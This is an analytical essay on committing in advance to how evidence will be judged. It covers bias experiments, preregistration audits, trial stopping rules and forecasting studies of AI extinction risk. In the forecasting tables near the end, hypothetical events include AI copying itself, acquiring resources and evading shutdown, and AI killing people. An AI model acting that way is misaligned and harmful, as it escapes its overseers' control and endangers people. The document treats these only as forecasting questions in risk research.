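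The original experiment is also famous for a stronger claim, that reading the same mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart. By the end, supporters said they were 1.5 points more in favour of the death penalty and opponents 1.7 points more against it. This claim has held up less well. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation in four studies, and polarization when participants reported their own change of attitude. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication has found polarization when it measured attitudes before and after instead of asking people how much they had changed. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that polarization happens to some people, but infrequently.

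Guess and Coppock point out that the 1979 experiment had no control group, because everyone read the same mix of studies. When they randomly varied how many studies people read on each side, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence. Even among people with the most extreme starting attitudes, each study against deterrence lowered belief in it by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. People seem to discount unwelcome evidence but still update in its direction, which in Bayesian terms means using a likelihood ratio that is too close to 1.

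### Asking people to be fair

If people read evidence selectively without noticing, telling them to stop may not help much. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared this approach with a more specific one in two experiments with 150 participants, one on evidence about social issues and the other on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. In the first experiment, some participants were told to be as objective and unbiased as possible. Others had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The second instruction reduced the bias more.

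Mind Hacks' *How to overcome bias* (2017) concludes that wanting to be fair isn't enough, because people also fail to imagine how else things might be. Considering the opposite seems to help experts too. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, in which a number someone has just heard pulls their own estimate towards it. Experts who first listed arguments against the number were less affected by it.

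"Consider the opposite" is similar to a pre-committed update rule, since both involve considering how one would treat the opposite result. But someone considering the opposite already knows the real result and has to imagine disliking it, which someone who commits in advance doesn't have to do. A written commitment also lets outsiders check whether it was followed.

### Choosing the criteria before the candidate

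Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen tested commitment directly in *Constructed Criteria* (2005), a set of three experiments on hiring. In the first, people evaluated a man or a woman applying to be police chief. The applicant was either streetwise with little formal education or well educated with little street experience. The evaluators also rated how important each of these qualities was for the job, and they shifted their criteria towards whatever credentials the man had. Those surest of their own objectivity did this most. In the second experiment, the job was a professorship in women's studies, and evaluators shifted their criteria to suit the woman.

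An evaluator could describe both applicants accurately and still choose the one they preferred by deciding afterwards what the job required.

The third experiment had 117 participants. Half rated the importance of the criteria before reading about the applicant, and half afterwards. Only those who rated the criteria afterwards favoured the man. *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment* (Roy, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024) describes this result as eliminating gender discrimination.

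This conclusion rests on only 117 people, split into at least four groups because the applicant's sex and the timing of the ratings both varied. The groups therefore averaged at most 29 members. With groups of this size, an experiment can reliably detect a change in the gap between the man's and the woman's ratings only if it is at least about one standard deviation, which is very large for the effect of a short instruction. A standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. Even if the people who committed first had rated the man and the woman equally, the true gap could have been as large as half a standard deviation. The experiment is good evidence that the order matters, but it gives only a rough idea of how much.

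### A contest with 30 entries

Roy and colleagues ran a much larger test that included several versions of the same idea. They invited other researchers to submit exercises under seven minutes long that might reduce favouritism towards good-looking people, and tested 30 of them on more than 20,000 participants. Nearly all the teams that entered had a member with a doctorate in psychology or a related field, and all had access to the task in advance.

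Participants reviewed 64 applicants to an imaginary academic honour society and had to accept about half. Each application included two grade averages, an interview score, a rating of the applicant's recommendation letters and a photograph. On a common scale, the four qualifications added up to 14 points for the stronger applicants and 13 for the weaker ones, so every decision had a right answer. Participants who did no exercise got about two-thirds of the decisions right, and their mistakes tended to favour the better-looking applicants.

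Eight of the entries resembled committing to criteria. The table gives their effects in standard deviations for the first round and, where Roy and colleagues retested them, for the second. A negative number in the last column means less favouritism.

| What participants did before judging | Effect on accuracy | Effect on favouritism |
|---|---|---|
| Learned a rule to accept anyone who met two of three cut-offs | +1.29, then +1.30 | −0.17, then −0.29 |
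| Learned a rule to accept anyone above average overall | +1.13, then +0.90 | −0.19, then −0.31 |
| Learned cut-offs with leeway for applicants "reasonably close" to them | −0.23, then −0.47 | −0.17, then −0.34 |
| Estimated the average applicant's scores, then wrote their own rule | none, then none | −0.16, then −0.20 |
| Picked one qualification and wrote a rule about it | none, then −0.31 | −0.19, then −0.16 |
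| Saw the range of scores, then wrote their own cut-offs | none, then none | −0.16, then none |
| Wrote a minimum for each qualification | none | none |
| Named the information they ought to focus on | none | none |

Roy and colleagues count four of the 30 entries as successes: the first two in the table, the one in which participants estimated averages before writing a rule, and an exercise in which participants practised on 32 applicants with feedback. The two-out-of-three rule raised accuracy from about 68% to 80% in the second round. The feedback exercise had much smaller pooled effects, 0.19 on accuracy and 0.10 on favouritism. Since the two best entries also included some practice, this suggests that their rules accounted for most of the improvement.

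All four had some effect in a third round, which added a political party's logo to each application, and in a fourth, with 2,162 people who said they had hiring experience. Their effects varied between rounds. In the third, people who had written their own rule favoured their own party less than people who had done no exercise, but favoured good-looking applicants just as much.

General appeals to fairness failed, as they had in 1984. Seven entries warned people about bias or urged them to avoid it, and none had an effect that survived retesting. Two more were meant to make people feel accountable, one by telling them they would have to justify a decision afterwards, and neither helped. One of the seven described how orchestras audition musicians behind a screen and invited participants to cover the photographs with a hand. Covering every photograph would have made it impossible to favour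 the better-looking applicants, but the group as a whole was as biased as people who had received no advice. Participants may not have thought they needed to cover the photographs, since about 84% of people in the groups that did no exercise believed that looks had played no part in their decisions.

### Why similar rules did not work equally well

Surprisingly, writing a rule after estimating the averages worked, but writing cut-offs from a given range did not. The cut-off exercise was arguably stricter, because participants also wrote their criteria on a sheet of paper that stayed in view. Roy and colleagues suggest that having to work out the averages trained people to look at the qualifications instead of the faces. That is plausible but untested, and part of the difference may be due to chance, since the two groups showed the same average favouritism in the first round and differed only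 in the second. Roy and colleagues also didn't check whether participants followed their instructions, so an exercise may have failed because people ignored it.

Many of the rules that people wrote themselves were not very good, which helps explain why they didn't make people more accurate. One participant required one grade average above 3.5, a second above 3.1, letters that were at least "good" and an interview score above 77. Someone who applied this rule perfectly would have been right 67% of the time, about as often as people with no rule. Another participant decided to accept only applicants who scored above 85 in the interview, which would have been right 62.5% of the time. A cut-off of 75 would have been right 72% of the time.

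Accuracy fell to about 65% with the "reasonably close" rule. The rule should have helped, since on one reading of the phrase it gives the right answer 70% of the time. Either it was too complicated to apply 64 times, or people chose unhelpful cutoffs for "close". The same vagueness would do more harm in the buffer below a safety threshold, because the person choosing the cutoff may care where it falls.

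Several of these rules reduced favouritism without reducing mistakes. They spread errors more evenly between the two groups of applicants, but the single-qualification and "reasonably close" rules also increased the total number of errors. The best rules in the contest did better on both favouritism and total errors because their designers knew which applicants were stronger and worked backwards from that, which isn't possible in most important decisions.

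### Recording the evidence before the comparison

Forensic scientists face a version of this problem, and their mistakes can send people to prison. An examiner who compares a smudged fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's clear one may start to see features in the smudge because the clear print has them. Knowing about the case can have a similar effect. Itiel Dror and Greg Hampikian (2011) gave DNA evidence from a real rape case to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. The original analysts, who knew about the case, had concluded that the suspect could not be excluded as a source of the DNA. Only one of the 17 agreed.

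*Linear sequential unmasking*, which Dror and colleagues set out in 2015, is a procedure for limiting how much a suspect's sample influences a forensic examiner's reading of the trace from the crime scene. The examiner studies the trace and writes down what it shows before seeing the sample. The examiner may then revise the first reading within limits, but must record the revision.

Bradford Ulery and colleagues (2015) had 170 fingerprint examiners mark the features of a print before seeing the one to compare it with, then let them change their marks. Examiners added or deleted features in about 90% of the comparisons they declared a match. In the one false match, the examiner had added almost all of the matching features during the comparison.

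Most of the revisions were probably harmless, because a clear print can help an examiner read a poor one correctly. Every examiner marked the first print in advance, so the study can't show how many errors marking in advance prevents. But without the earlier marks, nobody could have known that the false match was based on features the examiner found only after seeing the second print. Recording a first reading can therefore be useful even if the examiner can change it later, as long as someone reviews the changes.

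### Knowing what a clue is worth

People may not weigh evidence correctly even when they have been told exactly how strong it is. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) asked participants to work out which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. Some clues pointed to one suspect. Others were equally likely whichever suspect was guilty, a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so they should not have changed anyone's beliefs. Participants knew the probabilities of each kind of clue and earned money for reporting accurate beliefs.

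Participants who read a theft story revised their beliefs after 76% of the worthless clues. A second group solved the same problem with coloured balls drawn from an urn and revised after 64% of the uninformative draws. A third group read the theft story but saw a message that there was no new information in place of each worthless clue. This group still revised 62% of the time, but by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 14 in the group that saw the clues.

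The most striking revisions were jumps to exactly 50%. For example, a participant who strongly suspected one of two people might read an irrelevant detail about the investigation and go back to treating both as equally likely. Albertazzi and colleagues classed 37% of participants in the story group as following this pattern, against 22% with the urn and 9% with the explicit messages. They point out that someone could exploit this without lying, by supplying true but irrelevant details whenever the evidence starts to favor a conclusion they don't want.

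This result matters for anyone designing a pre-committed update rule, although it isn't an example of selective reading, because these participants didn't favour either suspect. Writing down a likelihood ratio does no good if people then respond to the story instead of the number. A rule would be safer if it required someone to calculate the new probability, and if evidence that is worthless under the rule were labelled as worthless when it reached the decision-maker.

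### Strangers and short tasks

Most of these experiments assigned people to conditions at random. So when people who chose their criteria first were fairer than people who chose them afterwards, the likely cause is the order, rather than one group being more careful by nature. Studies of real organisations can rarely establish that the order is the cause.

The drawback is that the participants were mostly judging imaginary strangers, for a few minutes, with little or nothing to gain from one answer over another. Vallone and colleagues found some evidence that involvement matters. After the 1980 US presidential election, they asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate press articles, and found no general tendency to see a bias against their own side. Few of the participants had strong feelings by then. But when pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students watched the same news coverage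 of the 1982 massacre of civilians in Beirut, each group thought it favoured the other. On a nine-point scale where 5 meant fair and higher scores meant a bias towards Israel, the pro-Israeli students gave it 2.9 and the pro-Arab students 6.7. If selective reading also grows with involvement, experiments on less involved people will understate the bias that a rule has to overcome.

The effects may also fade with time. Roy and colleagues measured the effects of their exercises straight away, and they note that in an earlier contest on racial bias, exercises that had worked immediately had no detectable effect a day later. A developer's commitment may have to last for months while its revenue depends on the result. The experimenter also decides when participants see the evidence and whether they can revise their criteria, whereas a developer that writes its own rule usually controls both.

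## The record of preregistered research and clinical trials

*Preregistration* means recording a study's hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the data, usually in a public registry that dates the entry. It is now the largest real-world test of deciding in advance how to interpret evidence. Unlike laboratory participants, who commit to criteria because an experimenter asks them to, scientists usually write their own plans, and their careers may depend on the results. A 1997 US law created the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov for trials of treatments for serious diseases, and within a few years many leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication. Economists and psychologists adopted preregistration in the 2010s.

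### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large randomised trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute between 1970 and 2012. Researchers nearly always publish trials of this size, so unpublished failures are unlikely to distort the comparison much. For each trial, they recorded whether the treatment had a statistically significant benefit on the *primary outcome*, the measure that decides whether the treatment worked. It did in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) and in 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%). All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

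Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Some of these benefits may have been real. But if the researchers had been free to choose their headline result afterwards, they could have presented about half the trials as successes, close to the rate before 2000. Seven of the 30 earlier reports didn't identify the primary outcome.

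Other things besides registration changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin note that routine heart care was improving, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. The later treatments don't seem to have faced tougher comparisons, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo.

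The later trials might also have measured outcomes that are harder to improve. Kaplan and Irvin list each trial's primary outcome, which allows a rough check. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which are easier to change than the death rate. But among trials that measured clinical events such as deaths, strokes or heart attacks, the share showing a benefit still fell, from 7 of 14 early trials to 1 of 21 later ones.

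Harder targets therefore don't explain the drop, but this doesn't show that registration caused it. Because every early trial was unregistered and every later one was registered, nobody can separate the effect of registration from everything else that changed. Twelve of the later trials had funding before the 1997 law, so their researchers can't have used the registry before they began. For comparison, 33 of the 120 very large trials (28%) in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. The later heart trials found one even less often, which suggests that registration explains at most part of the drop.

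### Publishing whatever the result

For a *Registered Report*, a journal reviews the plan before the study begins and agrees to publish whatever the result, which can remove much of the reward for a positive one. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

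A positive-result rate of 96% is implausibly high for an unbiased sample of what psychologists find. Even if every hypothesis were true, the average study would need a 96% chance of detecting its effect, and most psychology experiments are too small for that. If half of the hypotheses were true, studies detected true effects 80% of the time, and false hypotheses produced a positive result 5% of the time, about 43% of results would be positive, which is close to the rate in the Registered Reports.

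Part of the gap may reflect which hypotheses people test. Psychologists often use Registered Reports to repeat earlier experiments whose findings they doubt, and those hypotheses should fail more often. The format also combines a researcher's commitment to a plan with a journal's commitment to publish, and this comparison can't show which has the larger effect.

### Registering without a plan

Psychologists who preregister a study are expected to include an analysis plan, but economists aren't. In the American Economic Association's registry, researchers enter basic facts about a trial and choose whether to attach a plan, which about half do. Researchers can therefore check whether registration helps without a plan.

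In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) looked for *p-hacking* in 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. Researchers p-hack when they try different analyses, or report only some of them, to get a significant result, which in economics usually means a p-value below 5%. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. They counted 83 of the articles as preregistered, of which 44 had an analysis plan.

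P-hacking should produce too many results that are barely significant and too few that barely miss significance. Brodeur and colleagues used this and several other tests and found no evidence that preregistration alone reduced p-hacking, but preregistered trials with a plan showed fewer signs of it than those without one. In an earlier version of the study (2022), they estimated that having a plan made results near the threshold about 10 percentage points less likely to be significant. They also estimated that a significant result was 2.09 times as likely as a non-significant one to be published if the trial had no plan, but only 1.38 times as likely if it had one.

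The comparison of trials with and without plans covers only 83 articles, and careful researchers may be more likely to write plans and less likely to p-hack. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the benefit might not hold if journals required plans. Nobody at the registry vets the plans, so a researcher who wanted to keep options open could write a vague one.

A registration date also doesn't prove that researchers made their plans before seeing any data. Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as preregistered if the researchers registered it before it ended, by which time they could have seen some of the data. Only 29 articles met the stricter standard of registration before the trial began. Brodeur and colleagues also posted a plan for their own study after collecting the test results but, they say, before analysing them. Because they can't prove this, they ask readers to treat the study as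 exploratory.

### How often researchers depart from their plans

Even a detailed, dated plan constrains researchers only if someone compares it with the published paper. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They checked whether each report included every outcome that the researchers had specified before the trial began, and whether it declared any changes. They were looking for *outcome switching*, in which researchers drop a planned outcome, add a new one or swap a primary outcome for a secondary one without saying so.

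Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies between planned and reported outcomes. The trial researchers correctly reported 76% of their 97 planned primary outcomes and 55% of their 818 planned secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without disclosing that these were new.

All five journals endorsed guidelines that forbid this. Goldacre and colleagues sent them a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. The *New England Journal* correctly reported 96% of primary outcomes, the highest share of the five, but maintained that it could use its own judgement about which outcomes to report. Checking a trial took between one and seven hours, which may partly explain why the journals hadn't done it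 themselves.

The 87% figure measures how often rules were broken, and many of the breaches may have been harmless. Goldacre and colleagues chose not to judge why researchers had switched outcomes or whether the switches affected patients. They cite a 2015 review that included eight studies of how switching changed the results. In those studies, switching favoured significant findings in half of the trials.

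In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues analysed the replies of 20 research teams. Some argued that they should be trusted, or that switching outcomes doesn't matter if it leaves the main result unchanged. The team that ran a trial of blood pressure drugs said it had fixed its outcomes before *unblinding*, when researchers learn which patients received which treatment.

This defence has some force, because a choice made before anyone knows which group did better can't be slanted towards either. But the guidelines still require researchers to declare any change made after a trial starts, and without a declaration readers can't tell when or why the change was made. The blood pressure trial's researchers had also registered one set of outcomes in February 2015 and a different set in July, and their June protocol matched neither. This matters because a team with several plans on file can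 cite whichever one fits its paper.

Preregistered studies in psychology have a similar record. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, cites one audit that found departures from the plan in 59% of 98 studies and another that found them in 93% of 27. Both figures include departures the researchers disclosed. An audit of 20 gambling studies looked only for undisclosed departures and found them in 65%.

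### When to stop a trial

Medical trials also have rules that link a result to an action, and these are the closest scientific parallel to a safety threshold. In a long trial of a drug that might save lives, someone has to check the results before the end, because it would be wrong to keep giving patients the worse treatment. But if researchers check seven times and stop as soon as the p-value is below 5%, a drug that does nothing has about a one in six chance of appearing to have an effect.

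The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a solution in 1979. Researchers decide in advance how many times to look, and they require overwhelming evidence to stop early and less as the data accumulate. They measure the evidence by a *z-score*, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. In a single test, a z-score of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 5%. For K equally spaced looks, the boundary at look k is

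z = c × √(K / k)

where c is set so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial is 5%. For seven looks, c is about 2.06. The formula treats each batch of patients as adding to a running total and requires the same total at every look. A total that large would be very surprising after one batch but less so after six, so the required z-score falls.

The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, one of the early successes on Kaplan and Irvin's list, used a boundary of this kind. In the trial, 3,837 people who had recently had a heart attack received either propranolol or a placebo, and the researchers planned to check the number of deaths seven times.

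| Look | z-score needed to stop | z-score observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.46 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 3.86 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 3.15 | 2.37 |
| 4 | 2.73 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.44 | 2.34 |
| 6 | 2.23 | 2.82 |
| 7 | 2.06 | trial already stopped |

The trial could have stopped at its second interim analysis under the usual critical value of 1.96. It continued until the sixth, when the result was well past the stopping boundary, and ended nine months early. By then, 9.8% of patients on placebo had died, compared with 7.2% of those on propranolol.

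In trials like this, the investigators don't see how the treatments compare while the trial is running, so they can't adjust it to suit the emerging result. A *data monitoring committee*, usually made up of outside doctors and statisticians, reviews the results for each group and recommends whether to continue. Its members have little to gain from a positive result. An AI developer that runs its own tests and decides whether its model has crossed its threshold has no equivalent of this committee.

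Committees nevertheless treat the stopping boundary as a guideline. It usually covers a single outcome, so it leaves out side effects, the quality of the data and new results from other trials. A committee may continue a trial past a boundary to learn more about a drug's harms, or stop it before reaching one.

### The aspirin trial

In December 1987, the monitoring committee of the Physicians' Health Study recommended ending the aspirin part of the trial early, even though the outcome it was designed to test had not crossed a stopping boundary. The trial had 22,071 male American doctors take either aspirin or a placebo every other day, to find out whether aspirin prevents deaths from cardiovascular disease. The difference in these deaths between the two groups can't have been near any reasonable boundary, since the final report put the risk in the aspirin group at 0.96 times the risk in the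 placebo group.

The committee acted mainly because the doctors taking aspirin had fewer heart attacks. By the final count, they had 44% fewer, with a p-value below 0.00001. The committee also expected that the study could not detect an effect on cardiovascular deaths until 2000 or later, because so few of the doctors were dying. More than 85% of the participants who survived a heart attack had since been prescribed aspirin, which made the groups harder to compare.

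In effect, the committee switched the outcome that decided the trial after seeing the results. However, its members weren't defending their own treatment, the study's published reports gave their reasons, and the evidence on heart attacks was far stronger than an ordinary statistically significant result. Continuing would also have meant withholding aspirin from half of the doctors for years. But stopping meant that the trial never properly answered its original question.

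The choice of primary outcome also affects the comparison of heart trials before and after 2000. Kaplan and Irvin list heart attack as the study's primary outcome and count the study as a success. If they had used cardiovascular death, the study would have counted as a null result, and the number of successful trials before 2000 would have been 16 of 30.

### Is a flexible plan worth having?

Across the fields that Rubin reviews, about three-quarters of preregistered studies depart from their plans. Supporters often accept this and call preregistration "a plan, not a prison". Rubin argues that accepting these departures gives up the main benefit of having a plan.

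The view he criticises, which the psychologist Daniël Lakens has defended, is that a plan helps readers judge how easily a false hypothesis could have passed the test. Suppose a researcher plans three independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, and reports only the one that comes out significant. Readers who have the plan can work out that the chance of at least one false positive was 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

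A researcher may have a good reason to depart from the plan. For example, the plan may specify a test that assumes the two groups vary equally, and the data may show that they don't. The researcher then switches to a test that doesn't need this assumption, but would have kept the original test if the groups had varied equally. The full procedure therefore includes both tests, plus any others the researcher would have chosen in response to other surprises. Rubin argues that because nobody can list all of these, nobody can calculate the false-positive rate, and readers are no better off than they would be without a plan.

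Forbidding departures from the plan doesn't solve the problem, because the planned test is invalid whenever its assumptions fail. Rubin thinks preregistration suits work such as industrial quality control, where people understand a procedure well enough not to change it. He worries that in science it commits researchers to poor plans, and that once they have published a plan, they may unconsciously ignore good criticisms of it, avoid better tests or fail to explore their data.

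As an alternative to preregistration, Rubin (2020) suggested in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* that researchers explain their choices, publish their data and code, and show whether their conclusions hold under other reasonable analyses. Readers could then judge the analysis on its merits, whatever the researcher had intended.

According to Rubin, Lakens replies that readers can judge a departure from the plan by asking which other analyses were defensible and what results they would have given. This seems a better answer than Rubin allows, because an unknown error rate isn't necessarily a large one. Two tests with a 5% false-positive rate each can't produce a combined rate above 10%. In the example of unequal variation, the two tests will usually agree, so the true rate is probably much closer to 5%. By contrast, the trials that Goldacre and colleagues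 checked had an average of 12 planned secondary outcomes. If these were independent and the treatment did nothing, there would be a 46% chance of at least one significant result. Readers who have the original plan can tell a change of test from a switch to one of those 12 outcomes. Published data would help them less, since a researcher who measured 12 outcomes might release only three.

The worry about poor plans is harder to dismiss, since many of the rules that people wrote for themselves in the laboratory were not very good. Registered Reports address it by having reviewers criticise the plan while the researcher can still change it. Another safeguard is to let researchers depart from the plan if they declare and explain the departure. Imai, Toussaert and colleagues (2025) surveyed researchers about such departures in *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics*,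 and a slight majority found them acceptable, according to *Mapping Open Science*.

Goldacre and colleagues departed from their own protocol by adding two outcomes at the end of their project, and they declared both additions in their paper. They added one to compare their results with earlier research and the other because some editors had claimed that protocols were more reliable than registry entries.

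## Forecasters who said in advance what would change their minds

A research plan usually records how someone will analyse the evidence, but not how far the result will change their opinion. In studies described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists in world politics how confident they were in their own view of a situation, how probable an outcome was if that view was correct, and how probable it was if a rival view was correct. Those three numbers determine a Bayesian update. Once the outcome was known, Tetlock asked the experts how confident they were now and compared their answers with the confidence calculated from Bayes's rule.

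Suppose an expert is 70% confident in a theory under which a government has an 80% chance of surviving the next five years, and 30% confident in a rival theory under which the chance is 20%. If the government falls, the likelihood ratio for the expert's theory is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The odds go from 7 to 3 down to 7 to 12, so the expert's confidence should drop to about 37%. An expert who drops only to 60% has used a ratio of about 0.64 instead of the 0.25 they stated beforehand.

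Tetlock found that experts tended to change their beliefs less than their own stated probabilities required, and that those whose predictions had failed fell furthest short. Experts who explained most of politics with one big idea were especially slow to change their minds. Some experts defended their failed predictions by saying that the outcome had almost happened or was merely late. Others blamed a shock from outside politics, or said that the conditions for their prediction had never come about. Some admitted the mistake but thought it had been safer than the opposite one.

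Any of these defences can be true, and a near miss is evidence not included in the three original numbers. But experts whose predictions had come true were much less interested in how close they had come to being wrong. The experts also remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had. Someone who relies on memory may therefore think there is nothing to update.

### What a question is worth

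Tetlock later worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to collect similar statements about AI. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 specialists in AI or existential risk and three *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, by 2100. They then named reasonably likely events that would change that probability a lot. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

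Eight superforecasters gave two numbers for each question: the chance that the event would happen, and their probability of extinction if it did. They didn't have to say what they would think if it didn't happen, because conservation of expected evidence already determines that. With E for the event and X for extinction:

P(X | not E) = (P(X) − P(E) × P(X | E)) / (1 − P(E))

Many forecasters struggled to give consistent answers at first. Their numbers implied a higher probability for the event and extinction together than for extinction overall, which would make this formula's result negative. The survey prompted them to revise their answers.

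One question was whether, by 2030, AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of some important part of life. Freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for a year would count, as would keeping 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. One superforecaster put the chance of this at 0.5% and the chance of extinction at 0.1%, but would raise the extinction estimate to 10% if the event happened. The formula then gives 0.05% if it doesn't. In effect, this person's rule was to multiply the extinction estimate by 100 if the event happened and halve it if it didn't.

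The *value of information* of a question measures how much its answer should change a forecaster's belief on average, counting both possible answers. McCaslin and colleagues express it as a share of the forecaster's total uncertainty about extinction. For a probability p, the standard measure of uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This superforecaster's forecast of 0.1% has an uncertainty of 0.0114. The uncertainty would rise to 0.469 if the event happened, because a forecast of 10% is much less certain than one of 0.1%, and fall to 0.0062 if it didn't. The expected uncertainty after the answer is 0.005 × 0.469 + 0.995 × 0.0062, or about 0.0085. On average, the answer should therefore remove about 25% of the uncertainty.

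This answer was very unusual. The question's average score across the eight superforecasters was 3.55%, the highest of any question due to resolve by 2030, but the average among the other seven was only about 0.5%. Those seven thought the event more likely than this forecaster did, but on average it would hardly have changed their forecasts. The group's average stated update was a thirteenfold increase in the risk, and nearly all of that increase came from this forecaster.

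### Nine times as informative

McCaslin and colleagues compared the questions from their interviews with popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms, Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters (p = .025). Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

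In absolute terms, the average interview question would remove about 1.2% of a superforecaster's uncertainty, compared with about 0.1% for the average platform question. Without the one extreme answer, the interview average would be about 0.8%, still several times the platform figure.

A bigger problem is how the researchers chose the questions. They compared only 13 of the 75, and picked some of those because the same superforecasters had already rated them highly in a quick first round. They chose the platform questions for their popularity. As a check, they also included two randomly chosen questions that had done badly in the first round. One of these, on whether AI would buy goods and services by itself, scored 0.02%, below most of the platform questions. The result therefore suggests that interviews can produce some unusually informative questions, but it is weak evidence about the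 average of all 75.

A question's popularity seems to be a poor guide to whether its answer should change a forecaster's mind. Two well-followed platform questions, one about AI-made films and one about language models playing chess, scored 0.00%. A forecaster who promises to update on the chess results therefore commits to very little, even if the rule is precise.

The value of a question also depends on who answers it. For specialists worried about AI, the most informative question was whether, by 2070, there would still be no highly capable AI system that experts considered *aligned*, meaning it reliably pursues the goals its developers intend. The question scored 14.7% with these specialists and 0.37% with the superforecasters. Only four to six specialists answered each question, so these rankings could easily change with a larger group.

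### How far each side would move

In spring 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading, online debate and video calls. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% in the worried group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

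The two sides seem to have understood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. They also spent a long time on the project, a median of 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the worried participants.

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible *cruxes*, questions whose answers would move someone's forecast substantially. Participants then made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four longer ones. The table shows some of the median answers. In each pair of risk figures, the first is the probability of catastrophe if the event happens by 2030, and the second is the probability if it doesn't.

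| Event by 2030 | Worried group: chance of event | Worried group: risk if yes, if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25%, 23% | 1% | 1.0%, 0.10% |
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% | 17%, 23% | 0.25% | 1.3%, 0.10% |
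| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6%, 32% | 3% | 0.10%, 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28%, 17% | 5% | 1.0%, 0.02% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 25%, 25% | 10% | 0.10%, 0.10% |

The figures in a row come from different people, so they don't always combine into a consistent forecast. As in the interview study, the researchers calculated every "if no" figure from the other answers. Participants never directly said what they would think if an event didn't happen, although they expected most of these events not to happen.

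The row on economic growth is useful because saying in advance that a result won't matter is also a commitment. If growth reaches 4%, a participant who wrote "no change" can't easily present that growth as proof that they were right about the danger of AI.

### A question that both sides cared about

The question about METR's findings on self-copying AI was expected to do the most to bring the two sides closer. Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every worried participant, making 121 pairs, and calculated how much each question should narrow each pair's disagreement. The METR question, in its longer or shorter form, was best for 49 pairs. For the median pair, it was expected to close about 5% of the gap.

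That pair was Blake, a sceptic at 0.20%, and Yael, a worried participant at 22.9% (both names are aliases). If METR found the abilities, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%. If it didn't, Blake would move to 0.196% and Yael to 19.4%. Their answers imply likelihood ratios of about 1.1 and 1.5 for a positive finding, so neither regarded it as strong evidence.

The gap between Blake and Yael is now 22.7 percentage points. A positive finding would widen it to about 30 points, and a negative one would narrow it to about 19. Since both consider a negative finding more likely, they should expect the gap to shrink by about one point. They would agree slightly more because Yael would have become less worried after several quiet years, not because the evidence had persuaded Blake.

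A lack of findings could just mean that nobody looked hard for dangerous abilities. A good version of this question would require a minimum amount of testing before "no finding" counted as reassuring.

Some of the sceptics would have moved much further than Blake. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% on a positive finding, a likelihood ratio of about 10. Even after this large revision, the median sceptic would still be far below the worried group.

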